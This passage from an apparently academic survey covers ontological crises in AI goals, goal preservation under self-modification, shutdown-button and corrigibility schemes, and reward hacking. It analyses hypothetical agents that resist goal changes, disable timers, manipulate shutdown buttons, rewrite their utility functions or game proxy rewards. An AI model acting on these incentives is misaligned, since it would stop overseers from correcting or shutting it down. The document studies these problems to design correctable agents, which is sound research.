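AIXI never faces this crisis, because its objective depends only on percepts, and the set of possible percepts stays the same however much it learns. De Blanc rejects this solution because a reward is only a proxy for the changes in the world that a designer cares about. Potapov and Rodionov would keep the old representation and build new levels on top of it, so that the old values always remain defined. De Blanc instead lets the agent replace its ontology and tries to translate the goal into the new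 one.

### Translating a goal between two models

De Blanc's method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. In each cycle, the agent acts, the model moves to its next state with some probability, and that state produces a percept. The goal is a utility function on the states of the old model. To evaluate a state of the new model, the agent needs a map that links that state to one or more old states, with a probability for each. The state's utility is then the average utility of those old states, weighted by their probabilities.

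To find a good map, de Blanc asks that each model be able to simulate the other. The agent should be able to take a new state, translate it into old states, let the old model predict the effect of an action, translate the result back, and get nearly the same prediction that the new model would have given. The same should work in the other direction, and the two models should agree about percepts. With *φ* for the map from new states to old ones and *ψ* for the map back, the agent chooses both maps to minimise

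$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\varphi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\varphi T_1^x\psi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\varphi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi)$$

The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. *T*ˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states after action *x*, and *A* gives the probability of each percept in each state. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over all states. It measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. If something is certain to happen and the approximation gives it a probability *p*, the error is −log₂ *p* bits, which is 0 for *p* = 1 and infinite for *p* = 0. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each of the two terms about percepts, which does not fit the sizes of the matrices. The terms above follow his description in words.)

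De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor that it believes has four places. The agent can step left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. Intuitively, it should still go to the right end, though he allows that someone might make a strained case for the place next to it, since that is the fourth from the left.

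De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them step by step. The best of ten runs mapped the two new ends to the two old ends, the new second place to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It split the new middle place about equally between the old second and third. The new right end therefore gets a utility of 1 and every other new place gets 0.

The agent's percepts largely determine how the map matches places in the two models. Suppose the map treated the new right end as equally likely to be the old right end or the place beside it. The old model would then give the sight of the right end a probability of one half, when the agent is certain to see it, which is an error of 1 bit. A goal about the middle of the corridor is harder to translate. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four old places, the fourth place in the new model would get a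 utility of 1 and the middle place about 0.5. If the agent translates the new middle place into the old model and back, it recovers the middle place with a probability of only 28%.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models. His program found several local optima, maps that no small change improves even though better maps exist. He gives no guarantee that the best map preserves what the designer wanted. He also leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and new sensors or motors.

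Colthurst (2013) raised a more basic objection in a short reply. An agent might prefer higher numbers on a line of ten places, numbered 0 to 9, and then discover that each place is really ten smaller ones. If every new place inherits the utility of the old place that contains it, places 90 to 99 all score 9, so the agent has no reason to go beyond 90. A utility that kept rising would seem closer to the original goal. A commenter answered that de Blanc's map gives probabilities, so utility can change gradually from place to place, as it could in the middle of the corridor. But the method doesn't require this, because the map only has to produce good predictions.

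### A robot that can have copies

The weakness is more serious when the new model contains possibilities that the old one left out. Suppose a robot believes it is one program on one machine. Its model has two states, "alive" and "dead", and its goal is to be alive. It then learns that people can copy its program to another machine, pause it, and restore it from a file.

The robot could translate "alive" in two reasonable ways. Under the machine map, it is alive if the original machine is running its program, and under the program map, it is alive if any machine is running it. The two maps give the same result for every situation the robot has been in so far, because its program has only run on one machine. They differ when the original machine is gone and a copy of the program is running elsewhere.

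The difference could decide what the robot does in a fire. Suppose it has a 60% chance of escaping if it leaves at once. If it first sends a copy of its program to another building, the transfer is certain to succeed, but the robot's chance of escaping falls to 30%. Leaving at once scores 0.6 on both maps. Sending the copy first scores 0.3 on the machine map, so the robot leaves at once, but it scores 1 on the program map, so the robot sends the copy first.

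De Blanc's method gives an answer here only because the designer has already supplied one. The new model has to specify what the agent perceives in each state, including the state in which only the copy is running. If the agent's percepts are whatever the original camera sends, it perceives nothing in that state, so the machine map predicts the percepts perfectly and the program map has an infinite error. If its percepts are whatever any running copy of the program receives, the reverse is true.

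The rest of the formula does not favor either map. The simplest case has three states (the original running, only the copy running, neither running) that none of the robot's actions can change. Whichever map fits the percepts then has a remaining error of 2 bits per action. The physical predictions are also the same in both cases. The original camera goes dark and the copy's camera shows a room, so no picture from either camera could show that the designer had chosen the wrong map. Defining death as the end of perception leaves the same problem, because the definition does not specify whose perceptions count.

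Pausing causes a different problem. In the old model a dead robot never runs again, so a paused robot that will run again matches neither old state. Suppose every pause lasts one cycle, and let *w* be the weight the map gives to "alive" for a paused robot. The robot perceives nothing during the pause, which the old model predicts with probability 1 − *w*. It runs again in the next cycle, which the old model predicts with probability *w*. For a robot with only one action, the total error is −log₂(1 − *w*) − log₂ *w*. This is smallest when *w* is 1/2, so the paused robot counts as half alive. With nine actions it counts as 0.9 alive, because de Blanc's formula adds the error about the next cycle once for each action. But the number of actions a robot has doesn't affect how bad it is to be paused.

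Whether a copy of the robot counts as its survival depends on why the builders wanted it to survive. If its owner values it for its memory of family events, a copy with the same memory preserves what the owner cares about. If it is the first robot of its kind and belongs to a museum, a copy is no substitute. The robot's model of physics contains neither fact unless the model also includes the builders' intentions.

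Two essays take opposite positions on how much a new ontology should change. *Extension & Universality* (2015) holds that after a desirable change, the best decision should stay the best, given the best map. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) observes that changing an ontology generally means changing values, since nobody can want to explore other planets before learning that they exist. The corridor fits the first essay because walking right is still best, while copying fits the second because it gives the robot an option its old goal did not cover.

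### The diamond maximiser

Unlike de Blanc's two models, AIXI's models don't come with a list of states, which is the difficulty behind Anja's objection to Mennen's formula. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) turned this into the test problem of specifying an agent that, with vast computing power, would make as much diamond as possible. He chose diamond because it has a precise physical definition, which keeps the problem separate from the difficulty of describing complicated human values.

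The article *Ontology identification problem* on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. It then distinguishes two kinds of ignorance. The designers may not know what carbon ultimately consists of, or they may know this and still be unable to find carbon in the agent's model. A program that predicts AIXI's camera images might contain a detailed model of every atom, but there is no general rule for reading the amount of diamond out of it.

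Fixing the agent's ontology for good, in order to prevent the crisis, does not protect its goal. Arbital describes a version of AIXI, "AIXI-atomic", whose every hypothesis is a universe of classical atoms, so that it can always count the carbon. When this agent sees the results of quantum experiments, it cannot adopt quantum physics. The simplest explanation available to it is that its camera is connected to an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that is simulating a quantum world. It then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside that imaginary computer, and values the carbon around it only as a means to that end.

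A sensible agent would conclude that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons, and would keep making diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and reports no known formula for it. One suggestion is to restrict the agent to models with an explicit causal structure, so that its goal could refer to the causes of pictures of diamonds. Another is to search each new model for something that fits a description, such as a thing bonded to four similar things. This resembles Hibbard's specifications, with the search repeated whenever the model changes.

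Realistic agents may cope more easily with new physics than this example suggests, because they would also use models that contain tables and chairs. *Embedded Agency* suggests that everything people value exists only in such high-level models, so people can keep their values while their beliefs about atoms and quarks change completely. A robot that learned about quarks could likewise keep protecting its limbs. But *Embedded Agency* also raises the question of what happens to values when the high-level models themselves change radically. Copying is a change of this kind, because it affects what counts as one robot.

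### When a concept is sure to translate

Some concepts may be so well suited to the world that any good model has to contain them in some form. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when this is so. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Alice can stand for an agent before it changes its ontology and Bob for the same agent afterwards. Alice's latent *Λ* is natural if

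$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)\qquad\text{and}\qquad H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0$$

Under the mediation condition, on the left, once Alice knows *Λ*, learning about one part of the world gives her no more information about the other. Under the redundancy condition, on the right, where *H* measures remaining uncertainty in bits, either part alone is enough to work out *Λ*. The temperature of a gas in a closed container nearly meets both conditions. A thermometer in either half gives almost the same reading, and once the temperature is known, the exact positions of the molecules in one half give almost no information about the other half.

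Bob may use any latents that satisfy the mediation condition. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure Bob's latents determine her latent if and only if hers is natural. If it is natural, it can be determined from either part of the world alone, and anything that can be determined that way can also be determined from any latent that mediates between the two parts. Bob could also use *X*₁ itself as his latent, so Alice can be sure that his latent determines hers only if *X*₁ does. The same applies to *X*₂.

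This solves much of de Blanc's original case. His agent had a goal about temperature, so a good quantum model of the same gas must contain enough information to recover the temperature, even if atoms don't appear in it. The guarantee holds only if the old theory correctly predicted the two parts of the world in question and the new one explains all the interactions between them.

Since real concepts meet the conditions only approximately, Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version with error bounds. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch of flips leaves, on average, only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first. It follows that the coin's bias determines that result to within about 0.12 bits. Most of the uncertainty comes from the few cases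 in which the coin is almost fair.

Even a concept that is sure to translate may not be the one the goal referred to. The condition of the original robot is roughly natural, because its lights and the noise of its motors each show whether it is working. The contents of its memory are roughly natural too, because just after copying, they can be read from either machine alone. Both concepts should therefore reappear in any good new model, but the robot still has to decide which of them "alive" referred to. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents who want to communicate still face the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents.

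Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, from 2025, deals with whole systems of concepts. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation*, explains it with an information desk whose clerks answer visitors' questions from a set of notebooks, which stand for concepts. Each notebook is labelled with the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk must fetch every notebook with a relevant label. The aim is to minimise the amount of text the clerks fetch. If questions about fluids and about animal populations both need differential equations, putting the equations in their own notebook lets a clerk who is asked both questions fetch them only once. Eisenstat proved that any two nearly perfect ways of organising the same information must approximately correspond to each other.

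Demski points out that nearly perfect organisation is not always possible, and that the theory ignores the computation required. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat looks for weaker conditions because the present ones exclude many interesting cases. One is a picture of a tree, in which the shape of a branch gives some evidence about the shape of the tree. Another is a random walk, a path in which each step goes up or down by chance. Two people could divide the path into sections at different points without either being wrong. He expects that each concept in one system would then correspond to a few concepts in the other, instead of exactly one. If "alive" corresponded to several new concepts, the agent would still have to decide how much weight to give each.

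### Deciding what the goal meant

De Blanc's maps, natural latents and condensation are all ways of looking for the old concept in the new model. Other proposals assume that somebody must also judge what the goal was for.

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes a default for this judgement. If a valued thing turns out to consist of certain parts, those parts inherit its value. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat consists of the disordered motion of particles. They could conclude that warmth does not exist and nothing is worth having, or that warmth was particle motion all along, and value that. The article recommends the second reaction.

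This is a recommendation about values rather than a discovery about heat. Arbital accepts that an agent that has stopped caring about warmth is just as consistent as one that values particle motion, so consistency gives no reason to prefer either. The argument is addressed to people who are still undecided, most of whom would rather not end up valuing nothing. It seems persuasive for heat, where there is only one candidate to value in place of warmth. But Arbital also imagines that people had used one word for the warmth of a fire and the warmth of chilli peppers. Once they learn that these are physically different, the default no longer settles what they should value. The robot is in the same position when it learns that the machine and the program can be separated.

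Even the goal of making diamond involves such decisions. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, so a diamond maximiser that has just discovered neutrons must decide whether carbon-14 counts. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once we describe people in terms of brain regions and abilities, we can state exactly which of these chimpanzees have and lack, but we still have to decide how much to care about chimpanzees. Colthurst calls the standards behind such decisions "meta-preferences". He suggests that an agent might favour utility functions that are smooth, symmetrical or simple, but thinks mathematics can settle only part of the matter. For example, if a robot is cautious about one resource and discovers another, its old goal doesn't determine how cautious it should be about the new one.

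The agent could ask its programmers. Arbital warns that the agent's concept of a programmer may also fail to match anything in the new model. A critic in the discussion below the article replies that whatever method first taught the agent what a programmer is can teach it again under the new physics. The critic also thinks the diamond example makes the problem look worse than it is, because it tempts people to write the goal directly into one model of the world. The first point is convincing for new physics, because programmers still look and sound the same. It would be less convincing if the programmers had copies too, and the copies gave different answers.

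*Implications of automated ontology identification* raises a related puzzle about automating the whole process. Suppose an agent could learn to identify the right concepts from a limited set of answers to factual questions, and that identifying them requires an understanding of human values. Where did the information about those values come from? One reply in the discussion is that it came from an assumption about where the concept's true boundary lies, which means somebody made that judgement when setting up the problem.

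Stuart Armstrong's concept extrapolation is a way to reduce this judgement to a small, clear choice. The agent works out several goals that fit everything it has learned so far but call for different actions in the new situation, and can then ask a person to choose between them. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on a video game in which a character must reach a coin while avoiding monsters and lava. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same rewards. The experimenters then put the coin in random places and gave no further rewards.

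Armstrong and colleagues first trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels. Their own agent used an algorithm called ACE, which also looked at the first 50 moves of play in each of 50 new levels, without learning whether anything there earned a reward. From this it produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A "prudent" version of the agent maximised the average of the two. For the other version, a person looked at one image for each candidate and picked the coin, and the agent then practised in the new levels with that reward. They compared these agents on 50,000 new levels with a simple program that moved right and sometimes jumped.

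| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple program that moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

The standard agent did little better than the simple program, and in one level it kept jumping at the right-hand wall, leaving the coin behind. The ACE agent went back for the coin. One human choice raised its result about six percentage points above the prudent version's. It still missed the coin in 28% of levels, although monsters and lava may account for many of these failures. Armstrong and his co-author Rebecca Gorman work for Aligned AI, the company behind ACE. The algorithm is proprietary and the paper describes it only in outline, so other researchers cannot easily check how it found the right two candidates.

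Finding those candidates may be the hardest part outside a game. A related paper, *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026), studies when a learner's data varies enough to determine the hidden structure, and when that structure determines what will happen under conditions the learner has not seen. A robot in a fire could use concept extrapolation if it had both the machine map and the program map as candidates. Averaged over the two maps, leaving at once scores 0.6 and sending the copy first scores 0.65, so a prudent robot would send the copy first. Its owner could also have settled the question beforehand by choosing between a picture of the old machine and a picture of a new one with the same memories. But an owner who cared about something else, such as the robot having no duplicate, would find neither picture right.

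## Would an agent let its own goal be revised?

An owner who finds that none of the robot's candidate goals is right may want to give it a different one. If the robot judges this change by its current goal, it has a reason to resist.

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning books, it would work against its original goal from then on. An agent that can foresee this will guard its goal, even if it doesn't value having that goal for its own sake.

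### Proofs that an agent will keep its goal

Hibbard turned this argument into a proof in *Model-based Utility Functions*. At each step, his agent chooses an action and the policy that will choose its later actions, and it scores each pair by its present utility function. Hibbard defines the agent's current policy as the one that makes the highest-scoring choice in every situation. Another policy could score strictly higher only by making a better choice in some later situation, so no other policy can. The proof assumes that the environment cannot read or overwrite the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict gain.

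The same reasoning does not stop the agent from improving its beliefs. Hibbard points out that an agent improves its world model by looking back at its history but judges a new utility function by looking ahead to the consequences of adopting it. Its history can show that a prediction was wrong, but can show that a goal was wrong only if the agent already has a criterion for what would count as evidence of that. Armstrong draws a similar contrast between learning facts and learning values. The values an agent already has affect how willing it is to learn others.

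Whether an agent protects its goal depends on how it calculates the value of an action. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, compare three ways of doing this. Each gives an action *a* after history *h* a value of the form

$$Q(h,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[u(hae)+\gamma V^{\pi}(hae)\big]$$

where *e* is the next percept, *γ* is the discount and *V* is the value of what follows if policy *π* chooses the later actions. The agents differ in which *u* and which *π* they use:

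- The hedonistic agent scores the future by the utility function it will have by then.
- The ignorant agent uses its present utility function, and assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions whatever it does to itself.
- The realistic agent uses its present utility function, but predicts its later actions from the policy it will actually have.

Suppose a robot has ten days left and scores a point for each pebble it collects, up to ten a day. Its ordinary work brings in six a day. On the first morning, it has two other options. It can do its day's work and also rewrite its utility function so that every day scores 10, after which it has no reason to work and stays idle. Or it can take a shortcut past a strong magnet, which brings in eight pebbles that day but wipes the program that chooses its actions, so that it never collects another. Without discounting, the agents score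 the options as follows:

| Option | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work as usual | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Rewrite the goal | 100 | 60 | 6 |
| Take the shortcut | 62 | 62 | 8 |

The hedonistic robot rewrites its goal, the ignorant robot takes the shortcut, and the realistic robot goes to work. The realistic scores are also the numbers of pebbles that the robot would really collect. (Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent overlooks the damage from the magnet too, but it would still rewrite its goal if it took the damage into account.)

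Everitt and colleagues prove that these tendencies are general. A hedonistic agent can do no better than adopt a utility function that gives everything the top score. An ignorant agent is indifferent to changes in itself, so it may make a harmful one by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will do just as well by the original utility function, at least in the situations the agent reaches. Hibbard had shown that an agent that changes itself only for a strict gain will not change. The result for realistic agents is stronger, since Everitt and colleagues note that Hibbard's also holds for ignorant agents.

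Omohundro's argument therefore applies to realistic agents but not to every agent that maximises something. Everitt and colleagues say that agents built on the assumption that their actions cannot affect them are typically ignorant. AIXI makes this assumption, so it would have no particular reason to protect its goal. The theorem also does not rule out a realistic agent tampering with its percepts, since that leaves its utility function unchanged.

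### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine, designed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, may rewrite any part of its own program, including its utility function, but only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility as measured by its present utility function. Suppose the pebble robot spends its first day proving that a new search routine would let it collect seven pebbles a day instead of six. Over the remaining nine days, the routine would bring in 63 pebbles instead of 54, so the robot installs it. It would reject a rewrite that made it collect shells instead, because that would bring in no pebbles.

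An agent can occasionally serve its present goal better by adopting a different one. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with an example involving conflict between agents. Suppose a rival will steal 20 pebbles from the robot unless it expects the robot to retaliate, and the robot would lose 30 pebbles by retaliating. A robot that cares only about pebbles would not retaliate, and the rival knows this. If the robot visibly changes its utility function so that it values revenge, the rival leaves it alone, and the change saves 20 pebbles, which is a gain by the old goal. Omohundro mentions two other exceptions, which he considers less likely to matter. A utility function might refer to itself, or it might take up so much memory that the agent gains by deleting parts it does not expect to need.

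The demand for proof limits what such a machine can do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a program that has some property will keep it after its next self-modification. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) presents a related impossibility result for automatic gates that must approve or reject each update to an agent. The difficulty comes from programs whose behaviour depends on their own description. For example, a program could compute whether the gate will approve it and misbehave only if the answer is yes.

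These results do not refute the Gödel machine, because it can skip any change it cannot prove to be good, though it will then miss some good changes. A machine that relied on evidence instead of proof might miss fewer, but *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) warns that an agent that selects its own changes on limited evidence can overfit and keep changes that only appeared to help.

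Better evidence or stronger proofs would not lead the pebble robot to abandon pebbles as the wrong goal, because by its own standard they are the right one. A designer who wants to be able to change the goal therefore has to build in a separate mechanism.

### A change on a fixed date

The simplest mechanism is a timer, like the one that ends the training of Hibbard's agent and starts its mature utility function. Suppose a timer will switch the pebble robot's goal from pebbles to shells after five days. A realistic robot expects 60 pebbles if it disables the timer and 30 if it does not. It will therefore disable the timer if doing so means giving up fewer than 30 pebbles, the yield of five days' work. Everitt and colleagues describe the same problem in an agent that learns its values through changes to its utility function. A realistic agent of this kind would want to change itself so that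 it no longer learns.

The designer can remove this incentive by writing a single utility function that counts pebbles for the first five days and shells for the last five. The robot then has a reason to keep the timer working, and may even use some of its first five days to look for a good shell beach. But its utility function never changes, and the designer has to know on the first day that shells will be the right goal on the sixth. This approach suits a planned sequence such as training followed by work, but it cannot correct a mistake that nobody foresaw.

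### Compensating the agent for the change

A button lets people decide later whether to make the change, but the agent may then try to control the button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes Elliott Thornley's 2024 theorem about an agent with a shutdown button. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive and that its preference between two options does not depend on what other options are available. Such an agent will reliably prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen after a press.

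In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) suggested removing the preference by compensating the agent. He imagined a guard ready to blow up an AI at the first sign that it was turning against people. If the AI counts being blown up as no worse than succeeding, it has no reason to attack the guard first.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, worked out a version for a shutdown button. The agent takes an action *a*₁, observes *o*, which shows whether anyone has pressed the button, and takes a second action *a*₂. It has a normal utility function *U*ₙ and another, *U*ₛ, for use after a press. They combine the two as

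$$U(a_1,o,a_2)=\begin{cases}U_N(a_1,o,a_2) & \text{if nobody has pressed}\\[2pt] U_S(a_1,o,a_2)+f(a_1) & \text{if someone has pressed}\end{cases}$$

$$f(a_1)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid \text{no press};a_1]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid \text{press};a_1]$$

Their *U*ₛ rewards shutting down, but it could equally be a new goal. If the robot expects 60 points from its old goal without a press and 10 from the new one after a press, the compensation *f* is 50, so it expects 60 either way. After a press, the compensation is the same whatever the robot does next, so the robot does what is best by the new goal. An amount that the designer fixed in advance would not work as well, because the robot would try to prevent the press if the amount was too low and to cause one if it was too high, perhaps by alarming people on purpose.

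However, the formula depends on what the robot expects *given* that nobody presses the button, and the robot can influence this. In Soares and colleagues' example, the normal goal gives the robot 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the robot only watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score given no press is 10. The formula gives the robot the same score after a press, so it expects 10 either way and builds the arm. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news" and suggest that some form of counterfactual reasoning might prevent it.

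Armstrong's original version seems to avoid this failure. There, the guard's signal could set off a quantum measurement that nearly always triggers the explosives. The compensation compares only futures with the same past up to the measurement, so after tails the agent would be compensated for a future in which the coin had also landed tails, and would gain nothing by building the arm. But Armstrong proves that the agent's decisions before the measurement do not depend on the probability of an explosion, so it plans as if the explosives were almost certain to fail.

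Soares and colleagues consider another failure harder to fix. Until it learns whether anyone has pressed the button, their agent acts as if nobody will. Suppose the robot can build a helper with a stop button, or save one pebble by leaving the button out. It leaves the button out, however much harm the helper might do after someone presses the robot's own button, because the formula compensates the robot for that harm too. Arbital's *Utility indifference* therefore adds the requirement that an agent with a switch between two goals should want to preserve the switch, even if it can modify itself. Armstrong also warned that a self-improving agent might undermine the compensation, for example by giving more utility to turning against people in cases the compensation does not cover.

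### Accepting correction from someone else

Some recent proposals make accepting correction part of what the agent maximises, and let an outside party decide when and how to correct it. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) gives three reasons why that party might want to change an agent's goal. The designer may have specified the goal wrongly, the agent may have learned it wrongly, or people may come to want something else, perhaps because of what the agent has told them.

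*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that no single reward can meet all of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every environment where the agent can shut itself down or permanently fix its own reward at a high level, and where its reward mistakenly counts some disasters as good. Nayebi therefore gives the agent five separate utilities, weighted in this order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task.

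In the simplest case, the agent can act at once, switch itself off or wait for a person's approval. Suppose its task utility ranges from −10 to 10 and has a weight of 1, and that the other weights are 44, 30, 22 and 21. Acting at once lowers the deference utility from 1 to −1, which, at a weight of 44, reduces the total by 88 points. Even the largest possible improvements in truthfulness, caution and the task would add only 44 + 21 + 20 = 85 points, so the agent waits. Nayebi extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create other agents, but also proves that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrarily modified agent will ever violate the requirements.

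These weights work because the task's value has a limit. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for a different kind of utility, in which no amount of a less important good can outweigh a more important one. Such a ranking violates the continuity condition, as does the goal that puts survival strictly first, so neither can come from an ordinary reward.

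Hudson takes a different approach, which starts from almost any existing goal. The agent gets the ability to refuse an update at no cost, and then receives a reward for each action as if it had refused. With *Q* for the expected total under the original goal and *a*₀ for the version of the action that refuses updates, the new reward is

$$R_C(s,a_i)=Q_G(s,a_0)+\delta\cdot\mathbb{1}[i=1]$$

Here *s* is the present situation, *i* is 1 if the agent accepts updates and 0 if it refuses them, and *δ* is a small bonus for accepting. The agent considers only the reward for its next action, so it has no reason to make sure it keeps its goal afterwards.

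Hudson's example is an agent that has to reach a target but may receive a shutdown request on the way. It can prevent the request by detouring to press a button. Suppose the target is worth 10 points, the request arrives half the time, the detour loses the agent one point, and the bonus is 0.1.

| Choice | Original goal | Hudson's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
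| Go straight there, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent goes straight to the target under both the original goal and Hudson's reward, but it accepts a shutdown request only under Hudson's reward. It gains nothing by provoking a request, because it gets the bonus whether or not one arrives. It also wouldn't build an arm like the one in the coin example, because it values each action as if the resulting press would have no effect.

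Hudson proves that this method works for any goal that places no value on which goal the agent has. It also does not reduce performance before the first update request, provided that an action's outcomes do not depend on the agent's goal. Blocking updates would remain a problem if the agent could do it without losing anything, because the reward does not discourage it. The method also needs an addition to make the agent build successors that can be corrected. Thornley has proposed another way to keep an agent from resisting shutdown. The agent compares only histories of equal length, so it will not give anything up to extend its life. Hudson objects that this can reduce performance and does not guarantee that the agent will accept correction.

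Both Nayebi and Hudson give the agent a reason to accept a correction, but no reason to care whether the correction is right. A perfectly correctable robot will go on neglecting its memory if its owner never realises that the memory matters. And if someone else gains control of the update channel, the robot will accept their goal just as readily.

### Refining a goal without replacing it

The theorems about self-modification concern an agent that replaces its utility function, but an agent may be able to clarify its goal without replacing that function. Omohundro expects agents to want to clarify their goals. If a designer has left a goal implicit in a complicated algorithm, later versions of the agent might accidentally lose it while improving the code, so the agent has a reason to state the goal explicitly first.

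Whether a better statement of a goal counts as the same goal depends on whether the original statement defined the goal or only estimated it. If the maintenance robot's utility function is a list of parts that leaves out its memory, a realistic robot will refuse to add the memory, because maintaining it would take time from the parts already on the list. But the designer could have defined the goal as whatever the owner meant by "working order", with the list as a first estimate. The longer list is then a better estimate, and the robot has the same reason to adopt it as to adopt a more accurate map.

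Dewey's value learner works in the second way, so what it learns changes its estimates and not its objective. Two robots could therefore go through the same series of lists for years, although one of them would disable the process if it could and the other would protect it. (The second might still try to steer what it learns, if its rule of evidence allowed this.)

This kind of refinement cannot correct what the goal refers to. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent whose goal is to maximise people's inner satisfaction. Its designers expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The agent would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist if its designers tried to stop it from drugging people.

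It is also easy to describe a replacement as a refinement. Someone who switches from collecting pebbles to shells could say that they had always wanted beautiful things from the beach. To judge this claim, we need something that determined what the goal referred to before the switch, such as the designer's intention or a rule about evidence. If nothing did, as may happen when new concepts split an old one in two, it is partly a matter of choice whether the new goal continues the old one.

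### Whether a goal can change for a reason

In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard argues that people can rationally acquire values that their old values do not support. For example, someone might take a music course to learn to love classical music. She does not yet hear what music lovers hear, so she cannot fully state her reason for taking it, and she knows that the reasons she can give are inadequate. Callard calls such reasons "proleptic" because they stand in for a better reason that the student hopes to understand later. On this view, her effort is rational because of the value she is learning to see, even though she cannot derive that value from the ones she started with.

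Richard Pettigrew gives a more mathematical account in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He proposes that people whose values will change should maximise a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. The pebble robot could apply this using only its present and future utility functions, weighted equally. Working as usual scores 60 by both functions. Rewriting the goal scores 6 by the present function and 100 by the future one, an average of 53, so the robot works as usual. But if the future function has a weight of more than about 0.57, the average for rewriting exceeds 60 and the robot gives itself the easy goal. Using the method therefore requires justifying the weights and putting the different utilities on a common scale.

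A critic can reply that any rational change of goals depends on a higher standard that does not change. In Pettigrew's account, this would be the rule for averaging. Similarly, the music student must have some standard by which learning to love music is an improvement and learning to love gambling is not. The critic can say that if she had this standard all along, she has only refined her goal, and if she did not, the change simply happened to her. Callard rejects both descriptions because she thinks the student can be guided by a value she does not yet fully grasp. But a new gambler may also feel he has discovered something worthwhile, so a person's later approval cannot by itself show that the change was rational.

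The critic's reply is correct for a machine, but it does not help the machine's designer. A reward for following a given policy, like the reward for perfect prudence, makes that policy optimal, so even a program that reconsidered its aims as thoughtfully as the best human being would count as maximising a fixed objective. The designer would still have to trust the program's way of reconsidering goals before knowing which goals it would reach.

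## How do proxy objectives and learned goals behave in trained systems?

Designers who cannot state a goal in full usually train a system on a proxy and check how it behaves. Mathematical work from the early 2020s predicts that this will often go wrong. Since 2025, much more evidence has also come from language models, which developers now train by reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can score.

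### When a proxy is safe to improve

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when doing better by a proxy could mean doing worse by the goal. They call a proxy hackable if it ever ranks two policies in the opposite order to the goal. With *J*₁ for a policy's expected total by the goal and *J*₂ for its expected total by the proxy, this means that there are policies *π* and *π*′ such that

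$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\qquad\text{and}\qquad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy is unhackable if it never reverses the goal's preference between two policies. It may still treat two policies as equal when the goal prefers one of them.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values each clean room equally but rewards the robot for only one or two of them. The table gives the average score of four policies.

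| What the robot cleans | Goal: all three rooms | Proxy: attic and bedroom | Proxy: attic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attic, plus the bedroom with a 10% chance | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1 |

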